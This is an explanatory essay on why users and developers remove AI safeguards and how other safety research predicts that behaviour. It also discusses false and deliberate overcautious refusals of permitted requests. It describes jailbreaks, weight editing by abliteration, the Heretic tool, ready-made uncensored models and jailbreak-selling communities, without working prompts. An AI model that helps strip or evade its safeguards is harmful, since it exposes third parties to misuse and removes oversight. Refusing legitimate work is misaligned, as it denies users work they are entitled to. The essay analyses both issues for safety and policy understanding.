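# Why people remove the safeguards from AI models, and what their reasons show

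## What the safeguards are and how people remove them

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text how to reply to what a person types. People use these models to answer questions, draft documents and write software. Many models now also work as agents, which means they run commands and change files on a computer. A safeguard is anything a company or developer adds to a model, or to the product around it, to prevent harmful outputs or actions. A user or developer removes a safeguard when they do anything that stops it from working for them, whether for one conversation or permanently.

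What a person can remove depends mostly on how they access the model. An end user types into a finished app such as ChatGPT. A developer builds other software on the model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, while the model stays on the provider's machines. Other people have the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training that determine how it responds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private, but many companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, publish theirs. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it at home and alter it, and the original developer then has no oversight or control over it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

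### Four safeguards, in the order a request meets them

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the provider or developer gives a model before the user types anything. According to Anthropic's help page *System prompts*, every conversation in the Claude apps starts with one, which gives the model current facts about the company's products and encourages it to discuss topics factually and objectively. Much of a system prompt may therefore have nothing to do with safety, and only its safety instructions count as a safeguard. App users cannot delete those instructions. Anthropic's updates to the apps' prompt do not apply to the API, where developers can write their own instructions or use none. People who run open-weight models have the same freedom. Removing the instructions does not change the underlying model, and the safeguard returns when someone puts them back.

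The request then reaches the model, which may refuse all or part of it. Companies train models to do this. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, describes large numbers of workers teaching models when and how to decline. OpenAI publishes the rules it trains towards in its Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) requires the model to obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a "safe completion", a reply that helps only as far as it safely can. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which they can. For example, a hard rule prohibits helping a user make a bomb, but the policy against abuse is a default, so a user who wants the model to insult him for fun only has to ask.

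Training stores a model's tendency to refuse in its weights. End users and developers without access to the weights can at most get around refusals in a given conversation. Someone who has the weights can edit or retrain the model so that it seldom refuses, and every copy of the altered model carries the change. These "uncensored" models still refuse some requests. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Sokhansanj put unsafe requests to 20 altered models, which complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models.

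A filter is a separate program or model that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. Providers differ widely in how much filtering they let developers switch off. Google's *Safety settings* lists five filters that developers can adjust when they use its Gemini models, covering harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. All five are off by default from Gemini 2.5 onwards, because Google thinks the model's own training covers most uses. Developers can't turn off separate protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children. Microsoft lets every customer of its Azure cloud service adjust the filter thresholds, but customers need approval to turn the filters partly or fully off, and can apply only with a Microsoft account team or through an eligible programme. End users normally get the settings the developer chose.

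A provider's filters run on the provider's machines, so a person running downloaded weights at home has no external filter unless they install one. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a 10a Labs study of how altered models spread, found that the people who make these models target the refusals in the weights and leave external filters alone, probably for this reason.

The last safeguard, the permission prompt, applies only to agents. The agent asks its user for permission before it takes an action. In manual mode, the coding agent Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation. Unlike the other safeguards, this one is under the end user's control. Anyone using the program can change the mode for one session or set a new default. One mode skips almost all the prompts. Anthropic advises people to use it only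 in isolated environments where the agent can't do damage, and lets an organisation's administrators forbid it.

Anthropic itself has also begun to replace the prompts with another safeguard. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August 2026 new sessions on several subscription plans would start in a mode where a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, reviews most actions in the user's place. A user who accepts that default sees few prompts but has not removed a safeguard. Counts of people who "run without prompts" mean little unless they separate these users from those who skip all checks.

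### Four acts of removal and a milder alternative

Talk of "uncensored" or "jailbroken" AI runs together acts that differ in who does them and in what they leave standing.

People who use an uncensored model usually haven't removed the safeguards themselves. They pick a model that someone else has edited and uploaded to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Users no longer even need to have the weights. According to *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), an article from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, a start-up named Abliteration offers a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, with the built-in refusals removed. The company is apparently targeting developers who find the safeguards on mainstream models overcautious, but it still blocks its models from producing text about child sexual abuse or self-harm.

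A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, without changing the model itself. It takes no access beyond an ordinary account. Sokhansanj notes that providers can patch against jailbreaks but cannot patch a model on somebody else's laptop, so a jailbreak may soon stop working. Jailbreaks vary enormously in what they unlock. Anthropic has proposed rating jailbreaks that concern cyberattacks from 0 to 4, based on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how little effort they take and how easily others could find them. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new scores zero, however ingenious it is, so the number of successful jailbreaks is a poor measure of danger.

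It is mainly developers who delete a system prompt or a filter, and the provider often openly permits it. Google gives the example of a developer of video game dialogue, who may reasonably allow more content that the filter rates as dangerous. That developer removes a safeguard with Google's agreement and doesn't need a grievance to do so.

Switching off permission prompts differs from removing other safeguards because the prompts mostly protect the user's own files and accounts (or an employer's) from the agent's mistakes. A refusal to explain bomb-making, by contrast, protects other people from the user. A person who turns off the prompts is mostly accepting a risk to themselves, so malice can explain very little of why people do it.

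People can also leave every safeguard in place and switch to a more permissive provider. Venice.ai, which 10a Labs profiles, sells access to 144 models, including mainstream ones from OpenAI and Anthropic and others that it markets as uncensored. It commissioned one of the uncensored models from the maker of Dolphin, a well-known family of such models. Switching requires a new account but no technical skill. It overlaps with the first act when the customer switches to get an uncensored model. But a customer may also leave one mainstream company for a slightly more permissive one, and that switch would not appear in any count of altered models or jailbreaks.

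### False, disputed and justified refusals

Some kinds of refusal give people a fairer reason to remove a safeguard than others. Suppose a programmer finds a flaw in her company's login page, pastes the code into a chatbot and asks for help. Anthropic's published rules for the cybersecurity filters on its Claude Fable 5 model treat her request in one of three ways, depending on the help she wants.

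If she wants to repair the flaw, her request is benign under those rules and Anthropic does not intend to block it. Refusing would be a false refusal, meaning one that the provider's own policy does not support. If she wants a working attack on the page to convince her manager that the flaw is serious, her request falls into a class that Anthropic calls high-risk dual use, which covers work that both security professionals and criminals do daily. Anthropic blocks this class for now. The refusal is disputed, because it follows the policy but her request is lawful and she thinks the model should help. If she wants to use the flaw to plant ransomware on a competitor's site, the refusal is justified, because it follows the policy and she is asking for help with a crime.

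The code is the same in all three cases, and the last two requests could be worded almost identically. Anthropic accepts that in the dual-use class, a legitimate request differs from a harmful one only in context, meaning who is doing the work and what authorisation they have. A model or filter that has only the text can't check either.

Some false refusals are deliberate. Anthropic sets its filters with a "safety margin", a band of harmless or low-risk requests that it would prefer to allow but blocks so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A wider margin raises the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the safeguard blocks. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. The block on the programmer who wanted her login page repaired may therefore have been deliberate, even though the provider would class it as a false positive.

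A user whose request is refused can get the provider to lift the safeguard without changing the request. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton recounts how Claude Code blocked a request under Anthropic's usage policy and pointed to an application form. Helton applied and was approved for dual-use security work a few days later. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now grants such access in tiers. Applicants identify themselves and describe their work, individuals qualify only for the lowest tier, and Anthropic may later narrow or withdraw access.

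Sorting refusals this way requires a written policy. OpenAI says it publishes its Model Spec partly so that people can tell whether a behaviour is intended or a mistake. When a provider publishes no detailed rules, users and outside observers often cannot tell a false refusal from a disputed one.

### The candidate motives

Refusals are the obvious motive for removing safeguards. If false refusals drive removal, a provider can win people back by making fewer mistakes. Greater accuracy will not help if the cause is disputed refusals, because those people object to the rule itself.

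People have three other motives for removing a safeguard, even one that may be working well. The first is delay, because an agent that waits for approval does nothing until its user comes back. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because fatigue with permission prompts was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks altogether. The second is cost. Providers bill by the token, a small unit of text, and safety instructions and classifiers both use tokens, though Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's tokens when it announced the new default. The third is lost capability, since some people believe a safeguard makes the model worse at work it is allowed to do.

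Privacy gives people a good reason to run a model on their own computer, where no company can read the conversation. But it doesn't by itself explain why they remove the safeguards, because an unaltered open-weight model is just as private as an uncensored one. Privacy may matter more to people who also want fewer refusals. By default, Anthropic's programme for security professionals requires the company to retain data so that it can watch for misuse, so a researcher who wants fewer refusals and no records has a reason to look elsewhere.

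Some people object to safeguards on principle. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, told NPR in a report carried by WYSU that a very small set of entities decides what is acceptable, and that unrestricted models available only to the powerful would lock in existing power structures. Someone who holds that view would presumably want the refusals gone even if all of them were accurate. Others are curious what a model will do without its limits, which could account for many downloads that lead to nothing.

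Some people also want to cause harm. The same report describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building, and a user of a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls and was referred to Weidmann's tool. These cases show that the motive exists. We can't tell from them how common it is, because developers can't monitor models that run on private computers, and one person may have several of these motives at once. A penetration tester, someone whom companies pay to break into their own systems, could download an uncensored model because they are annoyed by disputed refusals, want to protect a client's privacy and dislike corporate rules, and the download would look the same as a criminal's.

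### How removal became easy

- Late 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and within days users were sharing jailbreaks. The best-known ones had the model play a character without rules.
- 2023: Capable open-weight models arrived, and with them the first widely used uncensored versions. The software developer Eric Hartford, who argued that a model should obey the person running it, released several that he had trained on data without refusals, and went on to create the Dolphin family.
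- 2024: Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), traced refusal to one pattern in a model's internal activity. Suppressing the pattern sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones. The finding underlies abliteration, a way of editing the weights that suppresses refusals without retraining.
- November 2025: Weidmann's tool, Heretic, came into use. Until then, 10a Labs write, the work called for a knowledge of how models function inside, and Heretic reduced it to a single command. By early 2026 the tool accounted for about half of new uncensored models.
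- Autumn 2026: Abliteration put its altered GLM-5.3 on the market at the end of August. In early October Hugging Face took down another altered version of the same model, which its maker had marketed for offensive cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that similar models remained on the site in November, some by the same maker. Hugging Face forbids models designed to break into systems or generate malicious code, and has not explained why it removed that one and left the others.

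## What research on other safety devices predicts

People bypassed machine guards, password rules and seat-belt locks long before anyone altered a language model. Researchers mostly attribute this to time and inconvenience, and partly to resentment at being forced. Hardly anyone in these studies seems to have wanted to hurt another person, so the research is relevant to ordinary users who remove AI safeguards, but we can learn very little from it about criminals who do.

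### Machine guards

A guard on a lathe or press is often a door with an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when someone opens the door. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a study for Germany's accident insurers, investigated why workers disable such devices. Of the 940 people who filled in its general questionnaire, about two-thirds were inspectors or safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that workers had bypassed just under 37% of the guards on metalworking machines. *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) split that figure into 14% bypassed permanently and 23% temporarily. These figures are based on estimates rather than a count of the guards, and the safety specialists inside the companies gave a lower estimate of just under a third.

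Of the reasons people gave in the questionnaire, 43% concerned time: working faster (22%), pressure to deliver (14%) and higher output (7%). Convenience also came up often. Ignorance or disregard of the danger came up about half as often as saving time.

Most of those respondents were describing other people's motives. In a second survey, inspectors examined 202 machines with bypassed guards and, where they could, asked the operators directly. About a quarter of the operators said the bypass made the work faster, and 9% said they couldn't do the work without it. The second claim was sometimes true, since 30 to 40% of the machines bypassed for set-up or automatic running offered no safe way to do the job with the guard working.

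According to DGUV's full report, bypassing a guard took about 12 minutes on average, and operators could nearly always undo it quickly. But in 69% of the cases where workers had bypassed a guard for a particular job, they left it bypassed when the machine went back to automatic running. If AI users behave similarly, someone who removes a safeguard to finish one blocked task will usually keep working without it, even on tasks it never interfered with.

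The operators also rated the bypass as much less dangerous than the inspectors did, with an average of 2.53 compared with 4.23 on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers treat the inspectors' rating as roughly correct. They attribute the gap to experience, because an operator who has worked a thousand times without an accident comes to believe that accidents don't happen.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a later survey, from 2020 to 2022, in which 839 respondents estimated that workers defeat safeguards on 27.2% of machines. This doesn't show a decline from 37%, because the earlier survey asked about guards and covered only metalworking. In the later survey, the figure for wood and metal companies was 39.6%. The survey is more useful for comparing types of device. While 45.4% of respondents said that workers defeat movable guards often or permanently, only 14.9%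 said so of devices such as light barriers, which DGUV describes as less of a hindrance during work.

ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks, treats the operator's motive for defeating them as part of the design problem. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), has a clause headed "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat" and an annex on how to assess that motivation. In the four-step procedure described in Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, the designer first follows the basic rules for choosing and fitting the device, then looks for anything an operator would gain by defeating it. NHP Electrical's *Safety Systems Must Be Designed For Productivity* (2014) gives examples: the job may go much faster without the interlock, or the guard may hide the work, restrict movement or force the operator to walk further. A designer who finds such an incentive should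 try to remove it, for instance by fitting a transparent guard, and make the device harder to defeat only if the incentive remains. ISO (2007) had already noted, in an amendment to an earlier edition, that an alternative operating mode can remove the temptation.

This research predicts that users will remove an AI safeguard more often the more legitimate work it obstructs, and will keep one that doesn't interfere with their work. Anthropic's separate access for verified security professionals looks a lot like an alternative operating mode. But the standard's order of priorities is based on engineering judgement, and neither German survey tested whether removing the incentives to bypass safeguards works better than fitting stronger locks.

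### Passwords and the compliance budget

Office workers get round security rules for similar reasons. For *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), Adams and Sasse collected 139 questionnaires, about half of them from one technology company, and interviewed 30 people at that company and a construction firm. Half the questionnaire respondents admitted writing passwords down. The other half left the question blank, so the real share may be higher. Several blamed the security rules. One employee had to write his password down because the company made him change it every month.

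Some rules also clashed with the way people worked. The technology company required individual passwords for work that teams did together, and staff shared them anyway. At the construction firm, staff objected to the opposite policy, a group password for personal information such as email.

Adams and Sasse found that having to get round one rule lowered people's regard for security in general, and some concluded that all password mechanisms were pointless. On this account, a chatbot that refuses a harmless question about medication makes its user less willing to respect a justified refusal later. A worker can ignore the monthly password change and still follow the other rules, but abliteration suppresses refusals generally, so a person who uses it because of one bad rule also loses the good ones.

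The study also found that most users were security-conscious when they saw a need for it. At the construction firm, where the threats were obvious, users handled their own passwords very well. If that carries over to AI models, explaining what a refusal is for should lead fewer people to remove the safeguards, even if the refusals stay the same.

*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) draws on interviews with 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the drawbacks and benefits of complying, both for themselves and, as they saw it, for the company. The paper describes a person's willingness to comply as being like a financial budget. Each demand uses up some of it, and past a certain point compliance falls off.

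For AI, this predicts that the refusal that drives someone away may be trivial, because earlier interruptions had already used up their patience. It also gives providers a reason to drop low-value warnings, which use up tolerance needed for more important safeguards. We can't tell from seventeen interviews how much tolerance anyone has or how quickly it recovers. The theory is also hard to refute without following the same users over time and counting their interruptions, because it allows any refusal to be the one that drives a user away.

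### Security advice as a bad bargain

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, goes further and argues that users who ignore security advice are behaving rationally. Suppose a fraction of users suffers some harm H each year, and following a piece of advice lowers that fraction by Δp. The advice is worth following only if

cost of following it < Δp × H

Herley complains that advisers usually check only that their advice has some benefit, and ignore the time users spend following it. The amount of time worth spending is often tiny. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours clearing up, advice that prevented every attack would have to take each user less than one second a day to save time overall.

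His estimate for phishing, in which criminals imitate a trusted website, is worse. About 0.37% of users fell victim each year. If each victim loses ten hours, the average loss across all users is 2.22 minutes a year. Checking web addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, about 164 times the average loss from phishing.

Certificate warnings, which browsers show when they can't confirm a website's identity, are the closest precedent for false refusals. Herley found that phishing sites almost never triggered them, because attackers mostly didn't use certificates, and he knew of no evidence that a warning had ever saved a user from harm. He concluded that, to a good approximation, 100% of the warnings were false positives, caused by legitimate sites with expired or badly configured certificates, and that users learned to click past them.

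American banks usually refunded stolen money, so customers did the work of preventing losses that would mostly have fallen on the bank. AI users are in a very similar position when the safeguards protect somebody else.

Herley's claim that users understand the risks better than experts do is the weak point in his argument. It was reasonable for passwords in 2009, when experts had little data on how often most attacks succeeded. The machine operators are a counterexample, if the inspectors were right about the danger. Of the 202 machines in the German study, 40 had already had an accident or a near miss, though not always because of the bypass. But people can act sensibly on a mistaken belief. They decide whether to remove a safeguard based on the harm they expect, so Herley's explanation of the behaviour can hold even where users misjudge the risk.

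### The seat-belt interlock and psychological reactance

From August 1973, the US federal road safety agency, NHTSA, required new cars to have an ignition interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had pulled out or fastened their belts. The agency had run hardly any trials. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) found only one study from before the rule, in which a third of the rental-car drivers said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car.

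The seat belt interlock in 1974 cars raised belt use at first. Researchers observing traffic in six urban areas found that 59% of drivers in 1974 models wore belts, compared with 28% in 1973 models that had only a buzzer and a light. A second study, in 19 cities, found 67% compared with 28%. The gain then shrank as many motorists disconnected or bypassed the interlock. According to a letter from NHTSA (1974), dealers could not disable it for a customer as part of a sale. The agency supported a wider ban, but that ban would have exempted owners.

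The conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly boasted of bypassing "this ridiculous interlock system" in her new car, and cited an insurance institute's finding that 41% of drivers of 1974 models had done the same. In the six-area count, 41% of drivers were not wearing belts, so her figure may be the same statistic described differently.

Congress soon barred NHTSA from requiring either the interlock or a continuous buzzer. The replacement was a light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds, which hardly anyone would bother to disconnect. It also had almost no effect on belt use. In a test with rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers who got the eight-second reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of those who got no reminder.

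The seat-belt interlock arguably failed more because of politics than because of its engineering. Although many drivers disconnected it, drivers whose cars came with it were still about twice as likely to wear a belt. A large number of removals therefore doesn't prove that an AI safeguard has failed, since it may still work for most people. Weakening a safeguard until nobody removes it is no improvement if it no longer protects anyone.

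Psychological reactance may explain more of the anger than lost time, which can't explain much because fastening a belt takes a few seconds. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that when people feel someone is taking away a freedom they thought they had, they want to get it back, and the forbidden option becomes more attractive. In a 1978 survey cited by the Transportation Research Board, Americans preferred automatic crash protection two to one over rules or devices that force behaviour. Nearly a third of the German machine operators saw the guard as harassment and thought the machine didn't need one.

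None of this research measured reactance directly, and people also had practical objections. Many found belts uncomfortable, and the interlock stopped drivers who only wanted to let the engine idle. But reactance theory predicts two things about AI that inconvenience alone would not explain. If two refusals block the same request and waste the same amount of time, but one includes a lecture and the other offers a choice, the theory predicts more removal after the lecture. It also predicts that some people will remove safeguards they have never run into, just because someone else imposed them.

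### A rule for when removal pays

Most of these explanations fit into one simple rule. It is only an illustration, and none of the researchers proposed it in this form. Removing a safeguard pays for a user when

I + V > E + D

Here I is the burden of the interruptions on the user, V is the value to them of whatever the safeguard blocks, E is the effort of removing the safeguard, and D is the harm they expect to suffer themselves without it. All four cover the same period, such as a year.

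Suppose a user gets 48 false refusals a year. Each wastes three minutes, for a total of 144 minutes (I), and the missing answers would have saved another 120 minutes (V). Setting up an uncensored model would take three hours (E), and the user expects to lose six minutes a year to the lack of safeguards (D). I + V is 264 minutes and E + D is 186, so removing the safeguards would save time. If the provider halves the number of false refusals, I + V drops to 132 minutes and the user is better off keeping the safeguards.

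If somebody has uploaded a ready-made uncensored model that takes ten minutes to set up, the right side falls to 16 minutes. To keep this user, the provider would have to get false refusals below three a year. These numbers are invented. But with any numbers, the easier removal becomes, the fewer mistakes a safeguard can make before people leave. Heretic and the ready-made models on Hugging Face have made removal much easier, so refusal rates that users put up with in 2023 may drive them away now.

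The theories disagree about how to calculate the left side. If the compliance budget theory is right, the tenth interruption is a greater burden than the first, so I grows faster than the number of refusals. Reactance would add the satisfaction of escaping a restriction, which could lead even someone who meets no refusals to remove the safeguards.

The rule does not include harm to other people. By this calculation, a user whose uncensored model helps to injure a stranger loses nothing, unless they count the injury because of conscience, the law or an employer. So removing safeguards can benefit each person who does it and still leave everyone worse off.

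### Why most blocks can hit harmless requests

When harmful requests are rare, a filter can be right about 99% of harmless requests and still be wrong most of the times it blocks something. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. If the filter blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, it makes 950 correct blocks and 9,990 mistaken ones. That means 91% of its blocks hit harmless requests.

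If the provider cuts the false positive rate from 1% to 0.05% and the filter still catches 95% of the harmful requests, it blocks only about 500 harmless ones. The share of blocks that are mistakes falls to about 34%. (These rates are made up for the example, and real ones have to come from tests of actual models.)

Honest users don't see that improvement in the share, because they send no harmful requests and every block they meet is a mistake, just as every certificate warning was a nuisance for Herley's web users. But they do notice how often they are blocked. Someone who sends 20 requests a day would be blocked about every five days at the higher rate and about every hundred days at the lower one.

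Users differ widely around those averages. A security tester's ordinary work looks like an attack, so a tester will probably be blocked far more often than someone asking for recipes. Both the base-rate arithmetic and the machine surveys suggest that removal will be concentrated among people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. A provider could have a very low overall false positive rate and still lose most of these users.

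### Where the analogy fails

A machine guard protects the operator's hands, and a seat belt protects the person wearing it. Someone who defeats either takes on most of the risk, which gives them a reason to stop once they understand it. Training can help by correcting an operator's low estimate of the danger. Many AI safeguards protect third parties, so a user who understands the danger perfectly may still see almost no risk to themselves. Warnings about the harm an uncensored model could do to strangers can then work only through the user's conscience. Permission prompts are the main exception because they protect the user, so the research on machine guards should apply fairly directly to approval fatigue in coding agents.

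The effort of removal, E, is also different for AI models. Bypassing a guard affects only one machine, so someone has to spend those 12 minutes on each. But a few determined people who upload uncensored models can lower E for thousands of others who would never have removed the safeguards themselves, and the machine studies include nothing comparable.

Workers also have managers, who may discourage them from defeating safeguards. In DGUV's later survey, respondents put the share of machines with defeated safeguards at 33% in companies where managers tolerated the practice and at 22.9% where they did not. The same people supplied both answers, so the link may partly reflect their perceptions, but a supervisor can at least see that a machine's guard is open. People who run a model on a private laptop have no supervisor watching.

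The remedy in ISO 14119 is meant for cases where a guard gets in the way of legitimate work. False refusals are such cases, and so are many disputed refusals. But a person who wants help with ransomware wants what the safeguard is meant to withhold, and no alternative operating mode can remove that motive.

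## What people who remove safeguards say

Research on machine guards and passwords suggests that people mostly remove safeguards to save time and trouble. People who speak publicly about removing them from AI models tend to give other reasons. Early jailbreakers said they did it for fun or out of curiosity, and makers of uncensored models talk about freedom and power. Their reasons don't refute the older research, because most of those who speak up are enthusiasts and toolmakers. Someone who only wanted one answer and got it from an altered model has little reason to tell anyone.

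### Why early jailbreakers did it

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, the first two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and averaged just under an hour. The researchers started with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each of them to suggest others. The group included academics, software engineers, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

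The researchers used grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from what participants say instead of testing a hypothesis chosen beforehand. They attached 265 labels to more than 2,000 passages, then sorted the labels into 16 categories and worked out how the categories were related. They stopped after interviewing 28 people because further interviews were adding little. This method is good for discovering motives that nobody had thought to list, but it can't show how common each one is. The researchers mostly avoided counts on purpose, using "most" for more than 14 participants and "many" for between 7 and 13.

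Most participants did it simply for fun. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Another wanted a fight scene between two fictional characters, got a story where they talked about their feelings and hugged, and found that more entertaining than a fight would have been. Some turned it into a game with a fixed goal, such as getting the model to explain how to raise the dead, and one challenged friends and family to play.

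Curiosity was also a major motive. One participant described wondering whether a model would do a particular thing, then spending an hour or two on trial and error. Others had more serious questions about what the technology would mean for them.

Many were also worried about harm. One wanted the public to see that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not have the technology under control, and that the models would fail against a clever opponent. The same person cared whether a company could stop its model from doing something when it tried, not whether the model said racist things. People with this motive want safeguards to work better, and break the existing ones to prove that they don't work yet.

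Some participants worked on professional red teams, which attack a company's systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. Others hoped that jailbreaking would get them hired. Many mentioned attention. One had posted ChatGPT's version of a rap song in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw it.

Hardly any of these motives depend on a refusal being wrong. The rule that removal is worthwhile when I + V > E + D treats E, the effort of removal, as a burden. For someone who enjoys the effort, it is part of the reward, and a stronger safeguard may make the attempt more attractive. Most of the participants who weren't professionals spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. Eliminating every false refusal would give these people no reason to stop.

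The study does not show, however, that frustration with refusals was rare. Inie and colleagues mostly set aside what their participants said about ordinary uses of the models, because they were studying deliberate attempts to get round the makers' intentions. Their first round of labels included "censorship" and "unwanted safety", but neither appears among the motives in the finished theory. The sample would also have missed a novelist who used a jailbreak to finish a violent chapter and never posted about it.

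The study also provides little evidence about malice. The participants said they had no interest in doing harm or breaking the law, but the researchers accept that people would be unlikely to admit to crimes in an interview. The researchers also recruited people who shared their jailbreaks openly, and then made the absence of malice part of their definition of red teaming, so criminals were very unlikely to appear in the results.

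The group was also unrepresentative because it was nearly all male, partly because only four of the twelve non-male people the researchers approached agreed to take part. One interviewee later helped the researchers label the transcripts, which may have brought the analysis closer to the community's own view of itself. The interviews also took place before the first widely used uncensored models existed. A person who downloads one of those today has no puzzle to solve, so the fun that drew people to jailbreaking is a much weaker explanation for the download, though curiosity could still explain it.

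Jailbreakers who want to expose risks have had trouble reporting what they find. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, a researcher outside a company's bounty programme, which pays for reports of flaws, has no safe way to report a jailbreak that gives help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Publishing the jailbreak would let bad actors use it before the company could fix the flaw. Its writers had to go through personal contacts at the companies, which most researchers don't have. Some researchers also refuse to join the programmes because they would have to stay silent permanently. So a person who jailbreaks a model for the public's benefit may end up either keeping the jailbreak secret or publishing it.

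### Where jailbreakers meet

In early 2023 the jailbreaking community was tiny. One person whom Inie and colleagues interviewed put it at "maybe at most like a dozen people on Twitter", who passed ideas around in group chats much as improv comedians do. Members credited each other and built on each other's prompts. Only one participant could remember any criticism for sharing jailbreaks, and it had happened once. When professional red teams started testing language models, they copied what Twitter users were doing.

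By December 2025 a Reddit forum called r/ChatGPTJailbreak had more than 229,000 members. Reddit then closed it without warning, according to the small technology site PiunikaWeb. In the notice that replaced the forum, Reddit cited Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal use of the site. Some people guessed that Reddit was protecting its deals to supply data to AI companies, but Reddit didn't mention those deals in the notice. The membership figure is a poor estimate of the number of jailbreakers, because joining takes one click and many members probably only read the forum, or joined years earlier and forgot about it.

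Some of the displaced members went to servers on Discord, a group chat service, and others moved their prompts to decentralised platforms. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* draws on work by Open Measures, an organisation that tracks online threats. It describes a wider network in which people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote the Open Measures report, thinks X (formerly Twitter) serves mainly for promotion, but called this more a subjective interpretation than a finding from data. The article doesn't connect this activity to the Reddit closure, so we can't tell how many former members went to places where criminals trade.

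Descriptions of the people who remove safeguards depend heavily on who is doing the research. Inie and colleagues looked for people who shared jailbreaks openly and found hobbyists and researchers. Open Measures looks for threats and found sellers. The security company Bitsight also tracks criminals, and Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, reports jailbreak activity in forums, Telegram channels and marketplace-style conversations between July 2025 and July 2026. Stevens adds that much of the early material was unverified and often didn't work. All three accounts could be accurate, but even together they don't show the proportion of hobbyists to criminals.

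Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) measured the complexity of more than 2 million real conversations, some from jailbreaking communities and others from general-purpose chatbots, and did not find jailbreak attempts to be significantly more complex than ordinary conversations. That suggests most jailbreaking takes no great skill, which fits a large and casual crowd better than a small group of experts. The prompts alone don't show people's motives, though, because a bored student and a fraudster could paste in the same one.

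Closing a popular forum makes jailbreaks harder to find for people who would only have copied one, but it may also hurt providers. Inie and colleagues point out that developers could close holes more easily because the community worked in public. Many of the techniques the researchers recorded had stopped working on the most popular models by the time they published. Companies can learn less from a private chat server. Members who move to Telegram may also meet people with worse intentions than their own.

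### The argument from ownership

People who make and distribute uncensored models have set out a more deliberate case. *Uncensored Models*, a May 2023 essay by Eric Hartford, the developer of the Dolphin models, is the best-known statement of it. Hartford's argument concerns models that people run themselves. He accepts that a public chatbot should resist questions about making bombs or drugs. He also calls OpenAI's training "pretty good" for general purposes and accepts that it gives the company political and legal protection.

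Hartford argues from ownership. "My toaster toasts when I want," he writes, and he says the same of his car, lighter and knife. He sees no reason why a model on his own computer should decide whether to answer him. He also accepts that users are responsible for what they do with the output. Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, also thinks of models as tools. He told NPR, in the report carried by WYSU, that a model processes and retrieves information much as a search engine does, and that criminal use is a consequence of this.

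The obvious objection is that owning a thing doesn't entitle anyone to use it against other people. Hartford posted one version of this objection himself in *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, after asking GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to rebut his essay. The rebuttal's first point was that the essay failed to acknowledge the risk of misuse. Hartford replied that both sides had some validity but his argument was stronger and, "of course, correct".

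There is some evidence of such harm. *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, reports that researchers from the security companies SentinelOne and Censys found criminals exploiting thousands of open models for crimes including scams, phishing and child sexual abuse material. But the summary attributes the problem to weak security on the platforms as well as the missing safeguards, so it doesn't show how many of those crimes required an uncensored model.

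The best reply is that societies allow many dangerous tools and punish the people who misuse them. Hartford also distinguishes wanting to know how a bomb works from building one. This reply is convincing for a knife, because one person with a knife can only do so much damage and the police can usually deal with it afterwards. It gets weaker as models get more capable, because punishment comes too late if a model helps someone cause an epidemic. Hartford was writing about small models from 2023. By the spring of 2026, the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the strongest private ones, according to the International AI Safety Report that NPR cited.

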